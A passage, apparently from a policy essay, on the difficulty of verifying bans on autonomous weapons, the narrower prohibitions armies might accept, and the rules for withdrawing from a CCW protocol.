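As with swarms, inspectors would struggle to check a difference that lies in software. Battlefield evidence is more useful. In Zaporizhzhia, for example, missing antennas suggested that nobody was steering the drones. A ban on use might therefore be easier to check than a ban on possession, though an attacker could fit an unused antenna to mislead investigators.

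Narrower rules have a better chance of being adopted. Armies have little use for a weapon they cannot confine to a set area or period, because it may attack their own troops. Most could accept a ban on such weapons, which would prevent some accidents but barely reduce destructive capacity. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would protect far more lives, but armies would have to give up more, since drones already cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine.

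A binding protocol would at least take longer to abandon than the Pentagon's directive. A state must give a year's notice to leave a CCW protocol, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting stops. But a government willing to break the law could change its weapons' software long before then.
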